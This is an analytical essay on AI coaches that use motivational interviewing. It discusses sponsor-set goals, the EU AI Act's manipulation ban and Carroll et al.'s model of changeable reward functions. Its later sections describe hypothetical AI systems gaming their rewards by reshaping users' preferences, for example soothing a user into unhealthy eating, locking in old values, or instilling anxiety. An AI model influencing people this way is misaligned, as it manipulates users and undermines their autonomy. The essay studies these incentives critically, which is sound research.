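*Motivational interviewing* is a way of talking to people who are ambivalent about changing. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it out of Miller's work with problem drinkers. If a counsellor argues that a client should drink less, the client tends to defend her drinking and may talk herself into continuing. So the counsellor tries to get her to argue for the change instead.

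Suppose Maya's coach asks how important running is to her, from 0 to 10, and she says 4. If the coach then asks, "Why a 4 and not a 1?", Maya will list her reasons for running. If the coach asks, "Why not a 7?", she will list the obstacles. Both questions are fair, but a practitioner who wants her to run asks the first one and reflects back what she says in favour of running (*change talk*). He neither argues with nor encourages what she says against it (*sustain talk*), and he gradually leads her back to the gap between how she lives and what she wants. After twenty minutes she has heard a good case for running in her own words, so the goal is less likely to feel like someone else's idea than one an AI wrote for her.

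Language models are already fairly good at motivational interviewing. In *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026) had 18 adults role-play coaching sessions about exercise with three coaches: an AI coach called Aimi, a human newly trained in the method, and an older kind of chatbot that follows a script. An expert scored the transcripts, and the table gives the median scores.

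| | Aimi | Novice human | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question asked | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Reflections that add meaning to what the client said | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |

These figures are only suggestive because they come from one rater, few participants and role-play instead of real problems. Participants rated the three coaches about the same, including on how motivated they felt. The result in the bottom row counts as success in motivational interviewing, but a user who is torn could overestimate her own enthusiasm after voicing roughly ten reasons for change for every one against.

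In motivational interviewing, practitioner and client are supposed to choose the goal together. But whoever deploys Aimi first writes a document that defines the target behaviour, and the system monitors what the client says to keep the conversation in line with it. This is unobjectionable if the client signed up for an exercise programme, but the document could just as easily specify prompt replies to work messages. Aimi would then try to draw out the client's own reasons for wanting to reply promptly.

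### When the practitioner should stay neutral

Miller and Rollnick saw that the technique could be used for the wrong ends. Their textbook *Motivational Interviewing* (2013) advises practitioners not to steer clients when the evidence suggests that steering would be useless or harmful. A practitioner who wants something different from what the client wants should say so and renegotiate what they are working on together. Steering becomes less appropriate the more the practitioner is personally invested in the outcome, and it is plainly inappropriate if the practitioner's interest may conflict with the client's. The textbook also rules it out when the practitioner has both a personal stake in the outcome and coercive power over the client.

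For some decisions, such as whether to donate a kidney, they recommend neutrality, which takes some skill. The practitioner asks about both sides equally and takes care not to show more interest in one. In Maya's case, he would ask why a 4 and not a 1, and then why not a 7.

Organ donation after death is a harder case. In a 2014 paper, Isra Black and Lisa Forsberg discussed whether hospital staff may use motivational interviewing when they ask a dead patient's relatives to consent. They hypothesized that it might raise consent rates modestly. They concluded that it would be permissible, though they couldn't rule out that someone would use it manipulatively.

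There is a good case for their conclusion. Other people's lives depend on the answer, the relatives can still refuse, and a family in shock may need help thinking about what the dead person would have wanted. But the relatives didn't come to the hospital for help deciding about donation. They are grieving, they have to answer quickly and can't change their minds later, and the benefit goes to strangers.

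Miller and Rollnick's guidance doesn't settle the matter, because it is unclear whether the nurse who asks the family for consent has a stake. She gains nothing personally if they agree, so if only personal gain counts, she may steer them. But her job may be to obtain consent, and her hospital may judge her by how often she does. It seems better to count the aim of the role as well. A car salesman on a fixed salary is still trying to sell the car, and the customer would be wrong to treat him as a neutral adviser. Software never gains anything personally, so if only personal gain counted, no AI coach would ever have to stay neutral.

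If steering the family is acceptable, it is because the lives saved outweigh the objection, though the objection still stands. (If the dead man had joined the donor register, staff could also speak openly for his wishes.) An employer who would like faster replies in the evening has no comparable benefit to weigh against the objection.

### What carries over to a machine

People may tolerate therapists' influence partly because it seems weak. An AI coach could be more persuasive. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Someone can donate once without coming to care about the cause, so this doesn't show that a coach can instil a goal. But the result makes it unwise to assume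 that a practice is harmless in an AI coach because it has been harmless in humans. Greater skill at explaining things clearly is welcome. Maya loses nothing if her coach is unusually good at describing how exercise helps sleep, provided it describes the downsides just as well.

A therapist who takes on forty new clients a year for thirty years will meet 1,200 people. Google's coach had hundreds of thousands of users before it went on sale. The larger number matters most because the coach's values are uniform. If a thousand therapists each move their clients one point towards their own view of how much ambition matters, and their views are scattered evenly around those of their clients, about as many clients move up as down and the average stays the same. A single coach talking to all of those clients would move them in the same direction. No single client would be worse off, but a society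 could lose some of its variety without anyone noticing, and a mistaken view about work or family would reach everybody at once.

Uniformity also removes a protection that clients have now. A client who clashes with her therapist can try another, and the drop-out study suggests that such clients do tend to leave. If a coach adapts its manner to each user, she may never feel that she disagrees with it, even while it steers everyone towards the same goals. But a company can correct a bad habit in every copy of its coach in an afternoon, which no profession can do with its members. It could also offer several coaches with openly different outlooks.

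An AI coach's constant availability is mostly a benefit. A therapist typically sees a client for an hour a week, while an AI coach costs far less and can answer at three in the morning, when the client is lying awake. But the time between therapy sessions is also useful, because the client can talk to family or friends and find out whether what the therapist said still seems true. An AI coach that is always available can fill that time, and it can reach clients when they are tired and easier to sway. One remedy would be for the coach to help at any hour with goals the client already has, but raise new ones only at times the client has chosen.

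An AI coach could in principle have less of a personal stake in the outcome than a human does. Therapists want to succeed and to be liked, and they may overrate clients who have come to agree with them. An AI coach needn't feel slighted when Maya refuses to run, but its training and instructions could still make it act as though it did. Miller and Rollnick's question about investment therefore has to go to the people who trained and instructed it. Miller and Rollnick also rely on practitioners to notice their own discomfort and stop to think, which nobody should count on a language model to do reliably. Its designers would have to decide in advance which subjects call for neutrality and when to bring in a human.

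Therapists are easier to hold accountable than AI coaches, but human coaches have much less of this advantage. A psychologist knows she can lose her licence for exploiting a client. In most places, anyone can call himself a life coach without holding a licence or following a code of conduct. An AI coach can't feel shame or be struck off, so responsibility falls on the company that provides it. If the law makes that company answerable for what its product says, users may be better protected than they would be with a lone, uninsured coach. But they are worse off than with almost any human helper if the company can disclaim responsibility in its terms of service.

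The clearest advantage of an AI coach over a human one is that it is easier to supervise. A therapist's supervisor usually hears about a session from the therapist, who may not have noticed what he was doing. Bondy needed recordings and trained raters to examine twelve short segments per client. An AI coach can leave a complete record, and if the user agrees, an auditor could search it for every time she said no and see what the coach did next. The auditor could also test the coach with the same refusal a thousand times before anyone uses it.

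AI coaches would make possible an experiment that research on value conversion has lacked, because nobody can give a therapist different values for half of his clients. A company could randomly assign consenting users to coaches that differ only in how much they favour, say, competition over companionship in exercise, and later measure what the users themselves value. The difference between the groups would show how much the coaches had influenced users' values, without relying on anyone's opinion of whether the users had improved. This advantage depends on someone outside the company being able to see the results.

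## Goals set by employers, insurers and developers, and the rules on them

Maya's employer chose her coach, pays for it and may be able to write some of its instructions, so the employer has far more say over the coach than it would normally have over her therapist.

The goals a coach works towards can come from the user, the sponsor or the developer. Maya wants to sleep better. Her employer might want fewer sick days, or faster replies in the evening. An insurer that paid for the coach would presumably want fewer claims. The developer wants Maya to keep using the coach and wants the sponsor to renew the contract.

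These goals largely overlap with the user's interests. If an insurer's coach gets Maya running, she is healthier and the insurer saves money. But the insurer also saves money if she learns to put up with a sore knee instead of seeing a doctor, which a coach could present as resilience. A developer gains from a user who sleeps well and recommends the coach to her friends, but also from one who feels she can't sleep without checking in with it.

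A goal isn't worse just because someone else profits from it. A friend who owns a running shop may be right about running, but his interest affects how far Maya should trust him not to leave things out, and how he is likely to take a refusal. A useful test is whether the sponsor would drop the goal if it turned out to be bad for her. An employer that wanted Maya to run for her health would drop the goal if she hurt her knee, but one that wants her to reply late at night has little reason to stop when she sleeps badly, unless her work suffers.

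### When an employer hires a human coach

Human coaches have long dealt with paying employers. The International Coaching Federation's *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2025) explains how members of this professional association should apply its code. Before coaching begins, the coach talks to both the client and the sponsor and draws up an agreement with them about roles, confidentiality, money and what the coach will report back. Many coaches write these reports with the client and let her decide who else sees them. The client can leave whenever she likes, and the coach may offer a closing session but mustn't press her to attend.

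The coaching agreement matters most when the sponsor asks for something awkward. *Ethics as Infrastructure*, from NBHWC, an American board for health coaches, discusses a human resources department that wanted confidential information about an employee. In the board's view, whether the coach may share the information depends on the coaching agreement, not on the department's interest in it.

A coach must also look out for conflicts of interest, and the International Coaching Federation warns that pleading ignorance won't help if someone complains. The coach can work through the conflict with everyone involved, seek professional advice, suspend the coaching or end it. If Maya's employer privately asked a human coach to get her to answer messages at night, the coach would have to raise this with her, and would presumably have to resign if the employer insisted on secrecy.

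The federation also tells coaches not to transfer their own values to clients, and to uphold a client's freedom to act on her own. Taken literally, the rule against transferring values doesn't cover case B, because the employer, not the coach, values prompt replies. The rule about the client's freedom does cover it, since Maya would still be acting on somebody else's values.

The code is less protective when conflicts arise. Coaches are supposed to resolve them in the best interests of all parties, including the employer, whereas licensed therapists must put the client first. The federation also admits that coaches who work inside an organization may be torn between their duty to it and the client's interest. An AI coach that takes instructions from the employer is in much the same position.

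The International Coaching Federation's *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) applies some of the same ideas to software. The standards are voluntary, and companies may certify their own products and choose which parts to claim they meet. An AI coach that meets the basic requirements tells the client it isn't human, gets her consent before it starts, is mostly non-directive, and discloses who created and owns the AI.

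It must also get her agreement before moving to a new "use case", meaning a new way of working towards an outcome she wants. Moving from Maya's bedtime to her inbox looks like a new use case, so the coach should ask first. But the requirement covers only the majority of new use cases, and a company could argue that a clear inbox is part of getting to sleep.

A bigger gap in the requirement to disclose ownership is that it would tell Maya which company owns the AI, but not what her employer has told it to do. The federation advises organizations to define their goals for a coaching system and check that it serves those goals. Its requirements on agreements and trust don't oblige the coach to tell the client what the goals are. At the advanced level, the coach also suggests new goals based on the client's "evolving preferences". This is reasonable if Maya's preferences evolved on their own,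 but if the coach has spent a month making her inbox seem important, it would be responding to its own influence.

### Is it enough to tell her?

Suppose the employer closes this gap by having Maya's coach tell her on the first day that her employer pays for it, would like faster replies in the evening, and has asked the coach to encourage them. One could argue that this disclosure is enough, because Maya is an adult who knows what her employer wants and can discount what the coach says accordingly. Employers often promote their values openly, at training days and on posters, and most people learn to ignore the posters.

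Disclosure works best against arguments. If the coach claims that an empty inbox helps people sleep, Maya can remember who is paying and check the claim. Disclosure works less well against praise, warmth and repetition, which may affect her in week six even though she read the disclosure on the first day. She may also be reluctant to refuse if she thinks her manager will find out. The International Coaching Federation warns human coaches that others may be able to read what is on a company's computers and phones, and Maya may well be using one.

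On a stricter view, a sponsor may *assign* some goals but not *instil* them. Maya's employer assigns a goal if her manager tells her that the job now includes checking messages until ten at night. She can ask for more money, complain to her colleagues or look for another job. If she stays, she can check them grudgingly and stop on the day she leaves. Her employer instils a goal if it gets her to want an empty inbox for its own sake.

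The best argument for this view is that an employer has more reason to question a goal it assigns than one a coach instils. Half an hour on 220 evenings a year comes to 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. If the employer assigns those hours, it may have to pay for them or put up with some resentment, which gives it a reason to ask whether the replies are worth it. If a coach instils the goal, the employer gets the hours free and Maya doesn't think anyone owes her anything, even if the coach was completely open about what it was doing.

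But employers ought to instil some values. A hospital needs nurses who care about washing their hands, because a nurse who does it only under supervision is a danger to patients. The medical course that Williams and Deci studied taught students to value attention to patients' circumstances, and few people would object to that.

These cases differ from case B. Patients need the nurse to hold the value herself, she could see that it was part of nursing when she chose the job, and the hospital teaches it in training, where she expects to learn such things. None of this is true of Maya's late replies. Some cases fall in between. A company that wants its sales staff to love competition can probably say so at a training day, but using a coach they confide in about their marriages is harder to defend.

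So disclosure is necessary in case B but isn't enough. The coach may tell Maya once that her employer would like faster replies, then leave the employer to take it up with her. It shouldn't spend weeks getting her to want the same thing. A human coach told to do that could resign, but software can't, so the company that sells the coach has to refuse the instruction when it negotiates the contract.

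An insurer that wants Maya to run has a better case, because she gets most of the benefit. It can offer her a discount for running, and she is free to decide it isn't worth it. If she has asked for help caring about running, and knows the insurer would save money, the insurer's interest is no reason for the coach to refuse. The insurer has no such case for teaching her to ignore her knee.

### What the EU prohibits

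The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on how to interpret the ban. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

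The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divides the ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act into four conditions. A coach breaks the ban only if it meets all four, and there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm.

**Somebody supplies or uses the system.** Both of Maya's cases meet this condition. The ban applies to the company that puts the coach on the market and to the employer that uses it, each within its own responsibilities. The Commission expects suppliers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to rule out prohibited uses in their contracts, so a supplier can't simply blame the employer's instructions.

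**The system uses a prohibited technique.** The Act lists "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Honest reasons for running, or even for late replies, are none of these. A guilt trip might be manipulative in the Commission's sense, which includes influence that a person notices but can't resist. The philosophers who think manipulation has to be hidden would disagree. The Commission also cites a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. An AI coach with a year of Maya's conversations could easily do this.

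A technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out. The European Commission says that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, citing Carroll and colleagues, or adopt them because they earn better human feedback. A coach that responded coldly to Maya after she missed runs, because users had rated cold responses more highly, could therefore meet this condition. An exception applies if the manipulation is only incidental and the supplier has taken suitable precautions against serious harm.

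**The technique distorts her behaviour.** It must have the aim or effect of "appreciably impairing" her ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to make a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission says an informed decision requires her to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. Even accurate information can mislead if the coach presents it in a distorting way.

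In case B, the coach might praise Maya for her empty inbox without mentioning her sleep or the employer's instruction. She would then lack much of the information she needs to decide, so this condition would probably be met. It could also be met in case A if guilt made it hard for her to think about whether running was worth the time. The ban does not cover ordinary persuasion.

**Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely.** This condition limits the ban more than any other. The Act doesn't define "significant", but the Commission suggests looking at how severe the harm is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Losing twenty minutes of sleep twice a week would be very unlikely to qualify, but losing an hour a night for two years might, especially if thousands of other employees had the same coach.

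Running is closer to one of the Commission's examples, though it looks safer. In that example, a wellbeing chatbot is supposed to encourage a healthy lifestyle but exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets some of them to exercise excessively, without rest or water. If a heart attack or similar harm is reasonably likely and the supplier hasn't taken proper precautions, the chatbot breaks the ban even though the supplier did not intend the harm.

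The main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Improperly changing what someone values isn't among them. So if a coach used guilt to turn Maya into a healthy and contented runner, it would probably not break Article 5(1)(a), however badly it had treated her. The Commission says the ban exists to protect autonomy as well as wellbeing, but a violation of autonomy has to lead to some further harm before the ban applies.

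There is a reasonable case for keeping the ban this narrow. A fine of 7% of turnover would be far out of proportion to making a user feel guilty about jogging, and the Commission says that authorities should interpret these prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. EU consumer, data protection and employment law still apply to conduct the ban doesn't cover. The Act separately bans most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work. Under the coaching federation's AI standards, an AI coach should assess the client's emotional state from time to time where the law allows it, but an employer in the EU that had an AI coach listen for stress in Maya's voice would probably be breaking the law.

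### Should the law protect preferences too?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act refers to distorted behaviour, whereas the worry about Maya is that someone has changed what she wants. Commenting on the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that the Act should also expressly prohibit AI systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" people's preferences. The final text still refers only to behaviour.

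Their main argument is that, because preferences and behaviour affect each other, a system could distort what someone wants now and cause harmful behaviour only much later, when nobody would connect the two. Suppose Maya's coach spends this year making her proud of always being available. A regulator looking for distorted behaviour this year would find none, because nothing much happens until she gets a new manager who takes advantage of that pride.

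The Commission's guidelines partly address this concern. Under them, the ban can apply before the harm appears if that harm is reasonably likely, and the distortion includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. But the authorities would still have to link the coaching to a decision, and the decision to significant harm.

The proposal's effect depends on whether it keeps the harm condition. If it does, the result in case B would be much the same, because Maya already acts on her new preference and the open question is how much sleep she loses. If it doesn't, the law would also cover the guilt-tripped runner, which seems right in principle. But it might also cover a great deal of advertising, which is meant to make people want things.

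A court would also have to decide what counts as distorting a preference. It can often check a belief against the facts, but it can't check how much Maya ought to care about her inbox that way, so it would have to look at how she came to care. Franklin and colleagues' definition of an informed decision offers some help, because it depends partly on whether the person understands how far an AI system could be influencing her. A law could require a coach to tell users when it is trying to change what they want, and on whose behalf. That would be easier to enforce than a ban on distortion, and it would at least expose the hidden version of case B.

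### What the rules leave open

The table compares how the coaching federation's code would probably treat a human coach with how Article 5(1)(a) would probably treat an AI coach that did the same thing.

| What the coach does | Human coach under the federation's code | AI coach under Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Explains honestly how running might help Maya sleep | Acceptable | Lawful |
| Uses guilt to make her a healthy, contented runner | Probably a breach | Probably lawful |
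| Tells her once that her employer would like faster replies | Acceptable if the agreement allows it | Lawful |
| Argues openly for late replies for several weeks | Probably a breach | Probably lawful |
| Does the same while hiding the employer's instruction | A breach | Depends on how much harm is likely |
| Plays on her insecurities to make her run through chest pain | A breach | Prohibited |

The law is clearest when the coach is either honest or dangerous, and most of the hard cases fall between these extremes. An AI coach that openly spends weeks promoting a sponsor's goal probably doesn't break Article 5(1)(a), although a human coach who did the same would probably violate the federation's standards. The federation can act against its own members, but not against a software company that never claimed to meet those standards.

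These conclusions cover only one article of EU law and one association's code. China has had rules on human-like AI services since July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should treat users and follow operators' instructions. A coach that Article 5(1)(a) permits may still break any of these. For now, whether an employer can have a coach work on Maya's attitude to her inbox may depend less on the AI Act than on what the coach's supplier will agree to in the contract.

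## Which of a user's changing preferences should count in the coach's reward

Suppose the company that sells Maya's coach rejects her employer's instruction and tunes the coach purely for her benefit. If it wants the reward to reflect what Maya wants, it still has to decide when to ask her. Before the coaching, she may dislike every attempt to interest her in a new goal, but afterwards she may be glad of them all.

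Developers usually avoid choosing among a user's changing preferences by treating preferences as fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people's preferences drift constantly, while a preference model reduces what they want to a single function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) proposes a model in which preferences can change and the AI system can influence them.

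### A reward function that can change

Computer scientists often model a system that makes a series of decisions as a *Markov decision process*. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every action in every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total score.

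This assumes that the scoring never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's frame of mind, written θ, which covers anything that affects how she scores the system's actions, including her beliefs and moods. Their model has five parts:

- *S*, the states of the world, such as whether it is raining;
- *Θ*, the frames of mind the person can be in;
- *A*, the actions the system can take;
- *T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)*, the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* and frame of mind *θ* to state *s′* and frame of mind *θ′*;
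- *R_θ(s, a, s′)*, the score that a person in frame of mind *θ* gives to that action and its result.

Because *T* covers θ as well as *s*, the coach's messages can change how Maya scores its later messages. Each frame of mind has its own *R*, so Maya at noon can score a message the coach would send at midnight, when she might feel quite differently about it.

In this model, the coach influences Maya if her frame of mind is likely to develop differently under its policy than under one that always does nothing. A reward gives the coach an *incentive* to influence her if every policy that maximizes the reward influences her. This definition includes side effects, so the coach need not be aiming at the change. It also requires specifying what doing nothing means, which is as hard here as it was for a budget on influence.

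If Maya would judge the same policy best in every frame of mind she could reach, the company could choose that policy. When no policy meets this standard, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*.

### Three pushes

Here is a small example, adapted from theirs. The coach talks to Maya three times, and each time it can either push her towards a new goal or leave the subject alone. In her starting frame of mind, she scores every push at −100. A push changes her by the next conversation, and the changed Maya scores every push at +100. Both score being left alone at 0. (If the coach does leave her alone, she goes back to her starting frame of mind.)

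Suppose the coach pushes all three times. The total depends on which Maya does the scoring.

| Whose scores count | First push | Second push | Third push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya as she is at the time (real-time reward) | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Maya as she is at the end (final reward) | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |
| Maya as she was at the start (initial reward) | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |

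If the coach leaves Maya alone, the total is 0 in every row. The situation is normatively ambiguous because Maya would at first want the coach never to push her, but once her preferences had changed, she would want it always to push.

Case A is one way to interpret the numbers. Maya gets home tired and doesn't want to hear about running. The coach brings it up anyway, and she goes for a run. By the next conversation, she is glad it encouraged her and would like it to push her on other evenings when she doesn't feel like running.

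In case B, the coach brings up her unread messages. She finds this intrusive, but she answers a few, and by the next conversation she likes having an empty inbox and wants the coach to keep her at it. The numbers are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the cases alike.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this point with two cases. In one, an AI personal trainer nudges Diana to work out while she is scrolling on her couch. In the other, an AI system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Because the cases have the same mathematical structure, no single formula can give the right result in both if the trainer should nudge Diana and the system should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues admit that even Diana's case is debatable, since she may have every right to be left in peace.

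One could object that the example looks ambiguous only because it omits whether the coach used reasons or guilt, who wanted the change, and whether Maya had asked for it. A developer could add some of this, for instance by treating "push with guilt" and "push with reasons" as different actions. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, identities and abstract values. The starting Maya's −100 would mean something different if she was merely tired than if she valued her evenings with her children.

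More detail would help, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because a thoroughly converted Maya might score the guilt at +100 too. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that developers could get everything relevant to such judgements from people. They suggest letting people score changes in their own frame of mind as well, but the changed Maya might score those differently from the original Maya, so somebody would still have to choose whose scores to use.

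### Eight ways to choose

The paper compares eight objectives, each of which tells a system whose scores to maximize. The table applies them to Maya's three conversations.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the coach should do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maya at each moment | Push every time |
| Final reward | Maya at the end | Push every time |
| Initial reward | Maya at the start | Leave her alone |
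| Natural shifts reward | Maya as she would have been by then without the coach | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maya at each moment, but the coach mustn't alter how her frame of mind develops | Leave her alone |
| Myopic reward | Maya now, for the next message only | Leave her alone, unless something else has already changed her |
| Privileged reward | One version of Maya, which the designer picks | Depends on the version |
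| ParetoUD | Every version of Maya she could become, each with a veto | Leave her alone |

**Real-time reward** judges each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment, which seems fair. The coach can upset Maya now if she will be pleased enough later, but it can also earn reward by making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Likewise, a coach might find it easier to persuade Maya that five hours' sleep is plenty than to get her to sleep longer.

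Real-time reward can even favor an action that every version of a person opposes. Suppose the starting Maya scores being left alone at 5 and a push at 0, while the changed Maya, who is more cheerful about everything, scores them at 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone. But leaving her alone three times totals 15, while pushing twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the first push changes her.

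This assumes that one Maya's points are worth the same as another's. There is no obvious way to check that, and if the two versions of her knew how the company used their scores, they could exaggerate. The starting Maya could protect herself by scoring a push at −1,000, which would bring the total for three pushes down to −800. The changed Maya could answer with +1,000, and both could keep exaggerating indefinitely.

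**Final reward** relies on hindsight, which is attractive when people learn from experience. But it gives no weight to what Maya thought before the change. The coach therefore gains from pushing her even within a single conversation, because the push changes the preferences that would have led her to score it at −100. Training a coach on final reward gives it an objective with the same fault as the argument "she'll thank me later".

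Under **initial reward**, the coach can't gain by changing the scores that count. This works in Maya's example, but if she had already loved late replies when she came to the coach, it would keep her that way and try to win her back if she began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They imagine a robot helping someone play a cooking game in which people come to like whichever task they do. If the player starts out liking only to serve soup, the robot has an incentive to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case she enjoys it. Asking the player again later may not help, because she will report the same values the system has held in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly warns that systems which hold people to their past preferences become steadily less suited to a changing world.

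Initial reward can even encourage a coach to change people. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system rewarded for fulfilling his original wish would therefore do best by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, as he first wanted, but is more unhappy about his water intake than before. The system succeeds by instilling a goal he never had. The paper calls this example somewhat implausible, but people use the same method when they set a clock ten minutes fast.

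A similar case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He does nothing about it unless his AI assistant encourages him, and once he becomes a poet, he hates it. Initial reward favors making him a poet and keeping him at it, because he originally wanted that. Real-time reward gets this case right, since it counts his misery.

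**Natural shifts reward** is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences a person would have developed without the system. If Maya would have grown tired of late replies by the summer anyway, the coach has no reason to resist that change. But the coach gets no credit for helping her reach better values than she would have reached alone. The reward also gives the wrong result for the poet, because he would have stayed ambitious if nobody had encouraged him, and that unchanged self still approves of the encouragement.

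**Constrained real-time reward** lets the coach please Maya only in ways that leave her frame of mind to develop as it would have without the coach. This protects her from case B, but it could also rule out ordinary help. The coach couldn't show her that she sleeps better after exercise if that might lead her to love running. Even offering her a choice might not be allowed. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had been unsure to begin with.

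**Myopic reward** is based only on the next message, so the coach gains nothing by changing Maya for the sake of later conversations. But if a colleague has already got her to love late replies, the coach will encourage them. Myopic reward also permits anything that pleases her immediately and harms her later, such as praise she hasn't earned.

**Privileged reward** lets the designer decide which version of a person to listen to, perhaps an unusually calm and well-informed one. If the designer picks well, the result can be fine. But Maya's employer might sincerely think her true self is the hard-working one, and nothing in the objective would correct that mistake. Even a good choice is not always enough, because a designer who picked the ambitious young man as the true self would still make him a miserable poet.

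### A veto for every self

**ParetoUD** is the paper's own proposal. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires that every version of the person would score the coach's policy at least as highly as inaction:

*EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀)* for every reachable *θ*

Here *EU_θ(π)* is the expected total score of the policy π according to frame of mind θ, and *π₀* is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the coach must use one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make it better for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

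This permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could talk Taylor into either, and the future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career was better. But both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system is allowed to persuade Taylor either way.

In Maya's example, the rule forbids the coach from pushing because her starting self scores three pushes at −300. If she had welcomed the idea of running and scored those pushes at +10 each, the rule would let the coach push in case A and still stop it in case B. One advantage of the rule is that it can distinguish the cases when Maya's own starting scores differ between them.

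The other seven objectives can all lead to a policy that some version of the person considers worse than having no system. ParetoUD avoids this without comparing one version's points with another's, but in many situations it leaves the coach unable to do anything. A persuasive coach might also be able to produce a Maya who disliked any help with sleep, and ParetoUD would give this strange, possible version of her a veto too.

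ParetoUD also isn't quite as safe as it sounds. It extends the test of asking for a person's approval both before and after a change, and it shares that test's weakness. Pettigrew's unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so ParetoUD would allow a push to adopt, even though it leads to a life the parent values far less. The rule ignores that loss because it does not compare the two selves.

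All these examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues assumed full knowledge of how people's scores change. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Still, real developers know much less about their users, so their position is harder.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll co-wrote, gives this as one reason to stop looking for the right set of preferences to satisfy. It suggests holding an AI system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate them. These standards would cover what the numbers leave out, including how a coach ought to treat someone who confides in it. But Maya's employer would presumably be among those negotiating them.

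### How far ahead the coach looks

The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the reward counts. If the coach pushes Maya in each of *H* conversations, the real-time total is

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2)

This is −100 for one conversation, 0 for two, +100 for three and +4,800 for fifty. Upsetting her once reduces the coach's reward at the start, and the longer the coach works with her, the more easily it makes up that loss.

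Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. It covers cases with a finite number of states and two possible reward functions, where each action's outcome is certain and a person who has changed can't change back. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change the person. The size of the initial loss doesn't matter, because it happens once and the gain continues. If changing Maya loses 1,000 points through her distress and then gains 2 points a day, the gains make up for the loss in about 500 days. A coach tuned for two years would therefore change her, though one tuned for a single year would not.

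*Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach* (2023) describes Sam, a text-based coach that suggests activities such as keeping track of one's smoking. Sam asks about the user's current state, uses the answers to choose how to persuade her, and asks in the next session how much effort she put into the activity. Its algorithm aims to maximize that effort over time, not just after the next message. This seems a sensible aim for people who want to quit, but the algorithm would work in much the same way for a goal they didn't share.

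A short reward horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to work and makes it less worthwhile to change someone slowly, but it also hides long-term costs. For example, a recommender system that optimizes only for the next step will choose a misleading headline because it gets a click today, even though it makes people trust the site less next month. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon can make other harmful strategies worthwhile, such as encouraging addictive habits.

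The incentive to influence users may not rise or fall steadily as the horizon lengthens. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction earns 1 point at every step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. If the steps were weeks, a company that tuned its coach on a twelve-week programme would teach it to exert this influence, while a company that used a six-month programme would not.

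It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a coach picks each message by predicting which one makes Maya most likely to renew her subscription in December. It plans only one message at a time, but the prediction already includes the effects of whatever usually follows. The company deploys the coach, collects new data, improves the predictions and repeats the process. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions become accurate enough, the coach ends up with the same policy as one that planned through December. A company could therefore believe it had chosen a short horizon when it had in effect chosen a long one by measuring success as renewal in December.

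### When the change is what earns the reward

In most of these examples, the system changes people because that happens to be a good way to satisfy them. Carroll and colleagues mention that developers can also easily reward a system directly for influencing people in a particular way. Their model implies that rewarding internalization would be an example of this, though they don't work it out.

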